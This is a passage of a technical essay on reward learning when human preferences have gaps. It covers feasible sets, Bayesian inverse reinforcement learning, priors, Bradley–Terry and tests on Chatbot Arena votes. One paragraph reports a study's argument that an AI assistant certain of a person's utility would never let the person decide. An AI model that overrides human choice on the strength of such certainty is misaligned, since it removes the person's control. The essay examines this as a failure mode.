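| Never leaves the suburb | 2 | 0 |
| Drives in and out for ever | 0 | 0.67 |

The observed driver comes first, and the hesitant driver ranks above the one who never leaves the suburb. The driver who goes in and out can't be ranked against either of these two. Going in and out is better if the observed driver dislikes waiting in the suburb, and worse if they dislike leaving the centre. With more states and actions there are more columns, and one policy rarely has the lower count in all of them, so most pairs that don't include the expert's policy stay unranked.

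These gaps have the form of incomparability, because replacing the driver who never leaves the suburb with the hesitant one is an improvement, yet the improved policy is still unranked against going in and out. But the gaps don't show that the taxi driver lacks a preference, since the derivation assumes that the driver has one reward and acts on it. Metelli and colleagues, for instance, place the expert's unknown reward inside the set. On that assumption, the driver ranks the two policies, even if they tie, but had no occasion to show it.

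One more observation can close such a gap, which also supports the epistemic reading. If the city banned waiting in the centre, the driver would have to choose between staying in the suburb and going in and out. If they went in and out, ζ(C) would be at most three times ζ(S), and every remaining reward would rank going in and out at least as high as never leaving the suburb, so the gap would be closed.

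The gaps also depend on the assumed model of behaviour, even for the same driver. Suppose the driver leaves the suburb 90% of the time and stays in the centre 80% of the time. The softmax set contains only shaped versions of one reward, so all its members rank every pair of policies the same way. Apart from the shared V(s₀), never leaving the suburb scores −4.61 and going in and out scores −1.21. Under the optimality model, the driver takes every available action at least sometimes, so all the penalties must be zero and all policies tie. The same record therefore gives a complete ranking under the softmax model and a tie between all policies under the optimality model, with no incomparable pairs in either case.

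The taxi driver may have no view on some of the pairs the set leaves unranked. If so, the match is a coincidence, since a driver with a firm view and the same behaviour would have produced the same set. The feasible set can never show that a person was unable to rank what they did against some alternative, which is the gap one would most want to detect. By definition, every reward in the set ranks the observed policy at least as high as every other policy.

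## Bayesian posteriors over rewards read as sets

The feasible reward set only separates rewards that fit the observed behaviour from rewards that don't. A Bayesian learner also attaches a probability to each reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach to represent the uncertainty that remains after the observations. To turn this distribution into a set or a partial order, an analyst has to decide how much of the probability to keep, and that decision affects which options stay unranked.

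### From a prior to a posterior

The learner starts with a prior p(r), which gives the probability of each reward before any observation. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under a given reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time, so each observed action counts as a separate piece of evidence. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the total from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. (The softmax model in the previous section instead allows for the person's own later mistakes.) The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the best action. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after the observations:

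p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × Π [ exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)) ],

where the product runs over the observed pairs of state and action, and the sum over all actions a′ available in s.

In the route example, suppose the prior for w is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7. Route A beats B when w is above 0.5, which has probability 0.5, and A+ beats B when w is above 0.444, which has probability 0.64. The commuter then takes A on a morning when only A and B are open. With β = 2, the probability of that choice rises from 8% at w = 0.3 to 92% at w = 0.7, so the posterior shifts towards high values of w. The probability that A beats B rises to 0.75, and the probability that A+ beats B to 0.86. A learner that assumed optimal behaviour would rule out every w below 0.5, but this learner leaves a 25% chance that the commuter took the worse route.

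The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few goal states probably have high rewards. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which has no explicit prior, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

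### Computing the posterior

The posterior rarely has a closed form, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes random moves between neighbouring points on a grid of candidate rewards, and accepts each move with a probability that depends on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one. In the long run it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Finding Q\* for each new reward means solving a planning problem, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when a move makes it suboptimal.

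Computing the reward from Q\* is much easier than computing Q\* from the reward. Rearranging the equation for Q, as in the previous section, gives the reward as Q\*(s, a) minus the discounted average of the highest Q\* available in the next state. The ValueWalk algorithm in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples values of Q\* and converts them to rewards this way. This avoids repeated planning, but sampling still becomes slow when there are many quantities to infer.

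*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) replaces sampling with variational inference, which finds the best approximation to the posterior within a convenient family of distributions. In QVIRL, a neural network takes a state and action and outputs a mean and standard deviation for Q\*, along with a list of numbers that determines how strongly this value is correlated with others. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over all Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data constrain differences between values more than the values themselves.

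The conversion to rewards involves a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and treats each result as Gaussian. A second approximation handles the softmax likelihood. The network is then trained to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

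Bajgar and colleagues tested the result on 100 random grids of 64 squares. The learner received five demonstrations of five steps each, from a demonstrator with β = 2. They took 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior and compared QVIRL with AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL's distance from the reference was 0.486, compared with 1.704 for AVRIL. The 90% intervals contained the true reward for 90.1% of squares with QVIRL, 88.8% with ValueWalk, and 52.1% with AVRIL, whose intervals were much too narrow.

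Policies planned from the average reward scored 75.4 for ValueWalk, 70.8 for QVIRL and −22.2 for AVRIL, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. QVIRL also learned Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that learns a single answer. When the learner could choose where the next demonstration should start, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries.

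Every simulated demonstrator in the coverage test had one reward and followed the assumed model. The test shows that QVIRL's uncertainty is about the right size under those conditions, but it can't show what the intervals would mean for a person who has no single reward.

### Three ways to turn a posterior into an order

One option is to apply the unanimity rule to the posterior's support, the rewards that still have some probability. If the learner assumes optimal behaviour, any reward that would make an observed action a mistake has zero likelihood, so the support is the part of the feasible set that the prior covers. This option fails under the softmax model, which gives every action some probability under every reward, so no observation ever eliminates a reward. Even if the commuter chose A over B a thousand times, the support would still run from 0.3 to 0.7, and A and B would still be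 unranked.

A second option is to keep a credible region, a set of rewards that contains a chosen share of the probability, and apply the unanimity rule to that. For a single weight, analysts often use the central region, which cuts off equal probability at both ends. With w uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, the central 95% region runs from 0.31 to 0.69. This includes 0.444, the crossing point for A+ and B, so they are unranked. As the level falls, the region shrinks towards 0.5, and below about 28% it no longer includes 0.444, so A+ ranks above B. The ranking of A+ and B therefore depends on the level the analyst chooses, even though the commuter and the posterior stay the same. Routes A and B stay unranked at every level because their crossing point is at the centre, 0.5.

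The ranking also depends on which region is chosen, even among regions with the same probability. The interval from 0.444 to 0.7 contains 64% of the probability and ranks A+ above B, but the central 64% region, from 0.372 to 0.628, leaves the two unranked. Two 50% regions can give opposite rankings, since the lower half of the range ranks B above A and the upper half ranks A above B.

If each reward has its own 90% interval, the probability that the intervals contain the whole reward function can be far below 90%. If the rewards of 64 squares were independent, the chance that all of them fell inside their intervals would be 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

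The third option is a probability threshold, which ranks x above y if the posterior probability that x is at least as good as y reaches some level τ. With a single weight, this gives the same order as a central region of level L when τ = (1 + L)/2, so 28% corresponds to 0.64 and 95% to 0.975. With more criteria, the two rules can give different rankings, and the threshold rule can produce cycles. Suppose the commuter cares only about speed, only about safety or only about scenery, each with probability one third. The three routes have the cyclic scores from the opening section, (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Each win in the cycle then has probability 2/3, so any τ up to 2/3 ranks the routes in a cycle. With n routes, a similar arrangement gives a cycle for any τ up to (n − 1)/n, so only τ = 1 rules out cycles in general. A credible region never has this problem, since the unanimity rule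 always produces a preorder.

### The prior decides more than it seems to

A uniform prior over w is not a neutral way to express ignorance, because it depends on the choice to describe the commuter by w. An analyst could equally well use the ratio w/(1 − w), which is the number of points of safety that one point of speed is worth. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 for w corresponds to 0.43 to 2.33 for this ratio, and a uniform prior over the ratio puts more probability on high values of w than a uniform prior over w does. A third analyst might use the inverse ratio, the number of points of speed that one point of safety is worth.

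| Uniform prior over | P(A beats B) | P(A+ beats B) | Central regions that rank A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.50 | 0.64 | below 28%, A+ first |
| w/(1 − w) | 0.70 | 0.80 | below 61%, A+ first |
| (1 − w)/w | 0.30 | 0.43 | below 14%, B first |

The three analysts have seen no data. They agree on which values of w are possible but disagree about whether A+ probably beats B. Applying the unanimity rule over the full range of w gives all three the same order.

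Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem with the most common uninformative prior for whole reward functions, which makes every reward between −1 and 1 equally probable. They proved that in some environments this prior makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any behaviour, whether the learner assumes optimal or softmax behaviour. For the taxi driver from the previous section, if each of the four rewards is uniform between −1 and 1, integration gives a 14% chance that the best policy is to stay put in both places, and a 29% chance for each of the other three deterministic policies. Staying put in both places is best only if neither place is much better to wait in than the other, or if driving is unpleasant enough, and relatively few combinations of rewards satisfy either condition.

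Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits the values and advantages that a reward generates, rather than the reward itself. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy gets the same share of the prior under the optimality model, and a similar result holds for softmax behaviour. They then take the centroid, the average of all the rewards in the feasible set that satisfy the limits. For an optimal expert, the centroid after rescaling is 1 for the expert's action in every state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. For softmax behaviour of the kind described in the previous section, the centroid is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

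A centroid is a single reward, so it ranks every policy. For the taxi driver it gives 1 for leaving the suburb, 1 for staying in the centre and 0 for everything else, which makes the penalties for the two untaken actions equal. Driving in and out for ever then incurs a penalty of 0.67 and never leaving the suburb a penalty of 2, so driving in and out ranks higher. The feasible set left this pair unranked, and the ranking comes from giving both penalties the same limit, not from the driver's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that the driver's reward really came from their prior, which they treat as a mathematical device for weighting policies equally. They note that the equal weighting may fail in a different environment, such as the same city during roadworks.

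### What more data can and cannot settle

The posterior odds between two rewards equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. If both rewards predict the same behaviour, this ratio is 1, so the odds stay at their prior value however much the learner observes.

Potential shaping creates many such pairs. One from the previous section is the taxi driver's reward of 1 for waiting in the centre and its shaped version, whose four values are −10, 0, 11 and 20. The two lead to opposite behaviour during roadworks. If each of the four values has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the first reward has 22 times the density of the second, and the ratio is the same after a million trips. With a standard deviation of 20, the ratio is about 2. The learner's prediction about the roadworks therefore depends heavily on the prior's standard deviation, which observing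 ordinary trips cannot correct.

Statisticians have found the same pattern outside reward learning. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that the data determine which region of parameter values fits, and the prior determines the posterior within that region. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) avoids this by inferring the region itself and putting no prior on the parameter within it. Applied to rewards, this approach would give a learner a posterior over feasible sets. More data would narrow that posterior, but the learner would not have to judge which rewards within a set are more probable.

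More data have a different effect when no single reward is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) studies the case where the process that produced the data is not among the hypotheses. Under the paper's conditions, the posterior still concentrates near the hypothesis that gives the data the highest average log-probability, or near the group of best hypotheses if several fit equally well. The posterior generally behaves this way, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where concentration requires stronger assumptions than the usual one, which is roughly that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the best fit.

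The commuter with no settled w might toss a coin whenever two routes are incomparable. If the choice is between A and B on half the mornings and between A+ and B on the other half, the commuter takes B half the time in both cases. No single w fits both even splits, because the first requires w = 0.5 and the second requires w = 0.444. With β fixed at 2, the best compromise is w = 0.471. After 1,000 mornings, the central 95% region typically runs from about 0.46 to 0.48. That excludes both 0.444 and 0.5, so the learner is almost certain that the commuter prefers A+ to B and B to A, even though the commuter has neither preference.

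The posterior alone does not reveal this problem. The learner could find it by checking its predictions against the commuter's choices. At w = 0.471, it predicts that the commuter takes A over B on 41% of mornings and A+ over B on 58%, but the actual rate is 50% for both. If the learner also had to infer β and saw only these choices, it could fit them with a β near zero and attribute the behaviour to noise.

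A credible region is also hard to interpret when the model is false. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), even if the quantity of interest can still be identified, a region that should contain it 95% of the time may do so at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%. The commuter who tosses a coin has no true w for the region to contain.

### Sets of probabilities, and whose indecision they describe

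An analyst who doesn't trust any one prior can use several. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. With the three priors in the table above, the robust answer is that A+ beats B with probability between 0.43 and 0.80.

The widest reasonable set of priors gives the same result as the unanimity rule. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes a "full ambiguity" set, in which the priors match on everything the data can determine and may take any form among parameter values the data can't distinguish. Suppose the data can't distinguish the values of w between 0.3 and 0.7. One prior in the set puts all its weight on w = 0.3, where B beats A+, and another puts all its weight on w = 0.7, where A+ beats B, so the probability that A+ beats B ranges from 0 to 1. Only comparisons that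 hold for every possible w have a probability of 1 under all the priors, and these are exactly the ones the unanimity rule returns. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reaches the same set without priors, by assuming only that the target reward is in the feasible set.

With a smaller set of priors, choosing the worst prior after seeing the data can conflict with choosing it beforehand. In Lim's example, a policy has an effect of size between 1 and 3, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and the decision maker considers only priors under which the average effect is zero. A study will report whether the effect is good or bad, and its report is right with probability p. Before the study, always approving the policy has an expected loss of 0 under every prior. But if the decision maker takes the worst prior separately for each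 possible report and averages the two losses, the result is 2p − 1. The worst prior after a bad report has an average effect size of 3, while the worst prior after a good report has an average effect size of 1. No prior the decision maker considers has both averages. Lim proves that, if all the priors make the same predictions about the data, the conflict disappears exactly when the choice of distribution within one group of values that the data cannot distinguish does not restrict the choice within another. The full ambiguity set meets this condition.

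Walley read such sets differently from the robust Bayesians, and Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains his theory through betting. Take a bet that pays 1 if A+ beats B. A learner might buy it for up to 0.43, sell it for 0.80 or more, and do neither at prices in between. To a robust Bayesian, some price in that gap is fair but the learner hasn't worked it out, which Miranda calls incompleteness. On Walley's reading, the learner may have no fair price at all, which Miranda calls indeterminacy. The mathematics is largely the same, because coherent buying prices are always the lower limits of the expected values under some set of probability distributions. The two approaches can differ when the learner updates on new information, unless the number of categories is finite.

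For beliefs, the two readings can lead to different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also against red than against blue. The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires it to be less probable. According to the encyclopedia, Katie Steele argues that poor access to one's own probability can't justify this pattern, because rational choices would still have to maximise expected value under a single probability, and no probability fits both choices. Other researchers think people choose this way because they suspect the person offering the bets of having rigged them.

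But even Walley's reading doesn't describe a commuter with no settled w. The probabilities in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning belong to the learner, so if they are indeterminate, the learner is undecided about the commuter's reward. Every hypothesis still gives the commuter's w a single value, and the bet on A+ against B still has a right answer. To represent an undecided commuter, each hypothesis would have to be a set of values for w, so that the learner could assign some probability to the commuter's own range being 0.3 to 0.7.

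## What a reward learner infers when the person's preferences have gaps

Suppose the commuter with no settled w rejects any route that another route beats on both scores, and takes one of the rest. A learner that assumes a single w will still find a value of w that fits these choices, at least at first.

### Why one demonstration always fits a single reward

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy as Pareto optimal, or undominated, if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In a finite decision process, any undominated policy is also optimal for a single reward that is a weighted sum of the person's rewards, with every weight positive.

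The proof starts from n(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's total under a reward r is Σ n(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in these counts. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses this formula for both discounted totals and long-run averages.

The possible counts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, because they only have to satisfy finitely many linear conditions. No count can be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the moves into it. Any numbers that meet these conditions come from the policy that takes a in s with probability n(s, a) / Σ n(s, a′). *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves this for long-run averages and shows that the corners correspond to deterministic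 policies.

If the person has k rewards, every policy has a list of k totals. Each total is linear in the counts, so the achievable lists also form a polytope. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show this for discounted totals in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

Now let v be the list for the policy the person chose, and consider every direction that leads from v to another achievable list. Because nothing dominates v, none of these directions raises one total without lowering another. The directions form a cone with flat sides, so a standard theorem provides a plane through v with the whole polytope on one side and every improving direction strictly on the other. The plane gives weights w₁, …, wₖ for which

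Σ wᵢuᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢvᵢ for every achievable list u.

Raising the i-th total alone is an improving direction, so wᵢ must be positive. The weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the single reward w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, so the person's policy is optimal for that reward.

The flat sides are needed to make every weight positive. If the achievable lists formed a disc, its topmost point would be undominated, but it would maximise only the weighted sum that gives zero weight to the horizontal score.

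The reward in the proof gives some weight to everything the person cares about, so a learner can't dismiss it as uninformative, as it could the all-zero reward. The proof also applies to a complete record of one policy, not just a single trip. A commuter who tosses a fair coin between A and B gets (2.5, 2.5) on average. If only those two routes are open, this average is undominated and is optimal for w = 0.5. The learner infers that A and B are equally good.

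#### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that policies can be randomised. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that if only deterministic policies are allowed, an undominated policy may not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose a new route D scores 2.2 on both speed and safety. Neither A nor B beats it on both scores, but its utility is 2.2 for every w, while the better of A and B always has a utility of at least 2.5. No w is therefore consistent with a commuter taking D when all three routes are open.

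Even this choice is consistent with a single ranking. A learner could rank routes by their largest shortfall from the best available scores. Route D falls short by 1.8 on each score, while A and B each fall short by 3 on one of them, so D comes first. Qiu and colleagues prove that every undominated policy, deterministic or not, is best under some weighting of such shortfalls.

The proof also requires all of the person's utilities to share one set of dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which two models differ in where two actions lead. Choosing between the actions at random in every period gives totals of 0.67 and 2.67 under the two models, while tossing a coin once and sticking to the chosen action gives only 0.5 and 2. With two models, the totals are not linear in a single set of visit counts, so the proof does not cover a person who is undecided between two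 beliefs about the roads.

### How repeated choices shrink and empty the set

A person's choices from different menus may not all fit a single reward. Suppose the learner assumes that the commuter has one fixed w and never makes a mistake. It isn't given the commuter's range, so it starts with every w from 0 to 1 as a candidate.

| Morning | Open routes | Choice | What the choice requires | Values of w left |
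|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A | w ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | A and B | B | w ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 3 | A+ and B | B | w ≤ 0.444 | none |

After the second morning, the learner has a complete ranking, with A+ at 2.85, A and B tied at 2.5, and C at 0.25. It treats the commuter's lack of a preference as exact indifference, so it predicts that the commuter will prefer A+ to B, because a small improvement should break a tie. The third choice contradicts this prediction and leaves no rewards in the set.

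If the commuter had taken A+ on the third morning, the learner would have kept w = 0.5 and detected no inconsistency. The set becomes empty once the commuter has taken A over B and B over A+ at least once each. If the commuter chooses by fair coin toss each time, there is about a 6% chance that the set is still not empty after five mornings with each pair.

The empty set is consistent with the proof because the two choices together form a dominated plan. Choosing A over B on the first morning and B over A+ on the second gives average scores of (2.5, 2.5). Choosing B on the first morning and A+ on the second gives (2.75, 2.6), which is better on both scores. A commuter who planned both mornings together would avoid the first plan. A commuter who decides each morning separately can end up with it, even though neither choice is dominated by the other route open that day.

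An empty set shows that at least one of the learner's assumptions is false, but not which one. The commuter may have no settled w, may have made a mistake on the third morning, or may have cared more about safety that day because the roads were wet. Or B may pass a bakery, which neither score measures. Economists would treat the wet roads and the bakery as the kind of private shocks that the softmax model is based on.

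The feasible set for an unrestricted reward is never empty, because it always contains the all-zero reward. Here the set can become empty only because the learner assumes that A+ is better than A.

In practice, a learner with a lot of data has to handle contradictory choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. Some choices among that many trips will almost certainly conflict. The usual remedy is a noisy model such as softmax, which never rules out a reward completely.

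### How a rational person comes to look noisy

Once the learner allows for noise, it treats the commuter's reversals as errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a fully rational person can appear to make such errors when forced to choose between incomparable options.

Their person has two utilities, ν₁ and ν₂. Whenever a choice is forced, the person draws a new weight w and picks the option with the higher value of wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂. The weights come from a Beta distribution, a bell-shaped distribution between 0 and 1 in the cases considered here, with parameters st and s(1 − t). Its mean is t, and a larger s keeps the draws closer to the mean. When s is large, the probability that the person picks x over y is approximately

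P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [ν′(x) − ν′(y)] / σ(x, y) ),

where

- ν′ = tν₁ + (1 − t)ν₂ is the utility at the average weight
- σ(x, y) = τ |[ν₁(x) − ν₁(y)] − [ν₂(x) − ν₂(y)]| measures the noise for this pair
- τ² = t(1 − t)/s
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

To derive the formula, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be x's lead over y on the two utilities. The person picks x when Δ₂ + w(Δ₁ − Δ₂) is positive. For large s, w is approximately normal with mean t and standard deviation τ, so this expression is approximately normal with mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|. The probability that it is positive is approximately Φ evaluated at the mean divided by the standard deviation.

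The noise is therefore largest when one option scores much higher on one utility and much lower on the other. For the commuter, let ν₁ be speed and ν₂ be safety, and draw the weights from Beta(50, 50). Then t = 0.5, s = 100 and τ = 0.05, and more than 99% of the draws fall between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Pair | Lead in speed | Lead in safety | Lead in average utility | σ | How often the commuter picks the first |
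|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.015 | almost 100% |
| A+ and B | 3.5 | −2.8 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 87% |
| A and B | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.3 | 50% |

At the average weight, A+ is 0.35 ahead of both A and B. Yet the commuter practically never picks A over A+, but picks B over A+ on about one morning in eight. A+ beats A at every weight from 0 to 1, so the "almost" in the table comes only from the normal approximation.

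#### What Bradley–Terry makes of these choices

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one reward and sets

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)])).

The softmax rule from the previous section takes the same form when the commuter chooses between two whole routes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes it as the standard model for learning rewards from human comparisons, including those that developers use to train language models.

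If a person chooses A and B equally often, the Bradley–Terry model must give them equal rewards. It then predicts that A+ beats both equally often, whatever reward A+ has. The commuter's rates of 87% and nearly 100% contradict this prediction, so enough observations of the three pairs can reject the model.

A learner that doesn't run this check gets a misleading answer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood to equal numbers of the three comparisons predicts that A+ beats A 94% of the time, A+ beats B 93% of the time, and B beats A 56% of the time. The fitted rewards imply a slight preference for B over A, although the commuter picks each half the time.

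The same pattern also counts against another simple model that Benavoli and colleagues discuss, in which the person has one utility function and can't distinguish two options whose utilities differ by less than a fixed threshold. If the person picks at random whenever they can't tell the options apart, a lead of 0.35 in both pairs means they either always choose A+ in both or choose at random in both. The model therefore can't describe someone who always chooses A+ over A but chooses it over B often, not always.

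#### What the lemma depends on

Benavoli and colleagues study how this mistake could affect an AI assistant that can act on its own judgement, do nothing, or let the person decide. If forced choices make a rational person look error-prone, and the assistant is certain of the person's utility, letting the person decide is never its best option. They argue that the usual data for aligning language models has this flaw, since annotators generally have to choose one of two answers even when they find them incomparable.

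The lemma shows that forced choices can have this effect, but not that people draw a new weight each time. Benavoli and colleagues point to research on two-stage choice, in which a person first rules out every option that another option beats, then uses a secondary rule to pick among the rest. If the secondary rule is fixed, the choices may show no noise. A commuter who always takes the faster of two incomparable routes picks A over B and A+ over B every time, as a commuter with w = 1 would. The learner then infers a firm preference for speed, although the commuter uses speed only to settle undecided cases.

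### Rival explanations of the same pattern

A person with a single utility function could produce the same three rates if some pairs are harder to compare than others, so rejecting Bradley–Terry does not show that the commuter has incomplete preferences.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops such a theory. Each option has one true value, but the person gets only a noisy signal of which of two options is better. The signal is clearer when the difference in value is large relative to the dissimilarity of the options, and clearest when one option is at least as good in every respect. Suppose a commuter weights speed and safety equally, and we measure dissimilarity by adding up the weighted differences. The ratio of value difference to dissimilarity is 0.35/0.35, or 1, for A+ and A, and 0.35/3.15, or about 0.11, for A+ and B. The theory therefore predicts that the commuter will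 choose A+ over A more reliably than over B, even if their preferences have no gaps.

Economists classify such models by which form of stochastic transitivity their choice rates satisfy. Suppose a person picks x over y and y over z, each at least half the time. The strong form requires them to pick x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The moderate form requires only the lower rate, and the weak form requires only at least half the time. The commuter picks A+ over A almost always and A over B half the time, so the strong form requires them to pick A+ over B almost always. They do so 87% of the time, which violates the strong form but satisfies the moderate one.

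According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), moderate stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a "moderate utility" model when choices from every pair are available. In this model, each option has one utility and each pair has a difficulty. Difficulty satisfies the triangle inequality, so if x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, then x can't be arbitrarily hard to compare with z. The noise σ in the forced-choice lemma also satisfies it, because σ is τ times the distance between the two options' values of ν₁ − ν₂. These values are 3.3, 3 and −3 for A+, A and B. The undecided commuter therefore behaves exactly like someone with a single utility ν′ who finds some comparisons harder, and no test of stochastic transitivity can distinguish the two.

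Changing tastes are at least as hard to rule out. A commuter might wake up each morning with a definite w, drawn from Beta(50, 50), and keep it all day. This commuter always has a complete ranking, but it changes from day to day. With one choice a day, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the undecided commuter who draws a weight only when forced to choose. Several choices on the same morning could distinguish the two, because the commuter with changing tastes would use the same w for all of them. But they would not distinguish that commuter from an undecided one who settles on a weight once each morning.

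### Limited attention

Xing offers another explanation, in which people miss differences that they would care about if they noticed them. The model starts from the reward a person would apply after taking in all the relevant information. If Δ is the difference in this reward between two options, the log odds of choosing the better one are

log odds = η + βΔ,

where β measures how much attention the comparison gets and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for the option shown first. Both can vary from pair to pair. An even split may mean that the options are close in value, or that a large difference is hard to see and β is near zero.

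This model can also reproduce the commuter's choices. Suppose the commuter's true w is 0.5, and occasional slips mean they choose A+ over A 99% of the time. With no default tendencies, β is about 13 for the choice between A+ and A and about 5.3 for the choice between A+ and B. The commuter then has a single reward and sees the difference between A+ and A about two and a half times as clearly as the difference between A+ and B. The model leaves out a commuter who considers every relevant fact and still can't rank the two routes.

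Xing gives an exact test for whether any single reward can fit a set of choice rates under Bradley–Terry. The test adds up the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons, flipping the sign wherever the loop runs against a comparison's direction. A reward that fits exists if and only if every sum is zero. In the commuter's loop from A+ to A to B and back to A+, the sum is 4.6 + 0 − 1.9 = 2.7, so no single reward fits. Equal attention to every pair would pass the test if there were no default tendencies, because it only rescales the reward.

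When the test fails, a Bradley–Terry learner can get even the ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the best, middle and worst options have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, people pick the best over the middle option 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. Most people pick the better option in every pair, but the middle option beats the worst by so much that Bradley–Terry ranks the middle option first.

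More choices of the same kind don't solve the problem. Xing proves that any set of rewards, combined with any levels of attention, can account for any choice rates if the defaults are free to vary. Even without defaults, the rates alone determine only βΔ, the product of attention and the difference in reward, so a small difference that the person sees clearly can produce the same choice rates as a large one they barely notice.

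Measurements other than the choice, such as response time, can help. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Every pair was either tied or had a correct answer, so the experiment provides no evidence about response times when there is no ranking to find.

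#### A test on votes about language models

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Inconsistent loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, weighted by how often each pair appeared. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, where such loops arise only by chance, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one run in twenty. A single score for each model therefore does not fully explain the votes (p = 0.008). Using one anyway lost only about 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss came from sampling noise.

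These loops could come from unequal attention, from combining votes by people with different tastes, or from combining votes on different questions. A single voter might also find some answers incomparable, but the data can't isolate this cause. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the result to a p-value of 0.06. A voter who declares a tie may think the two answers are equally good or may be unable to rank them, and the recorded vote is the same in both cases.

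## Recovering a partial order from pairwise comparisons

The most direct way to find out which options a person leaves unranked is to let them say so. Suppose a learner can show the commuter any two routes x and y, and the commuter answers "x", "y" or "neither". If the answers contain no mistakes and together form a partial order, the learner only has to decide which pairs to ask about.

### Which questions are necessary

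We can add a fifth route, A++, with scores of (5, 1.4). It ranks above A+ at every weight in the commuter's range, but it still ranks below B at w = 0.3 and above B at w = 0.7. The full order is A++ over A+ over A over C, with B above C and unranked against the other three.

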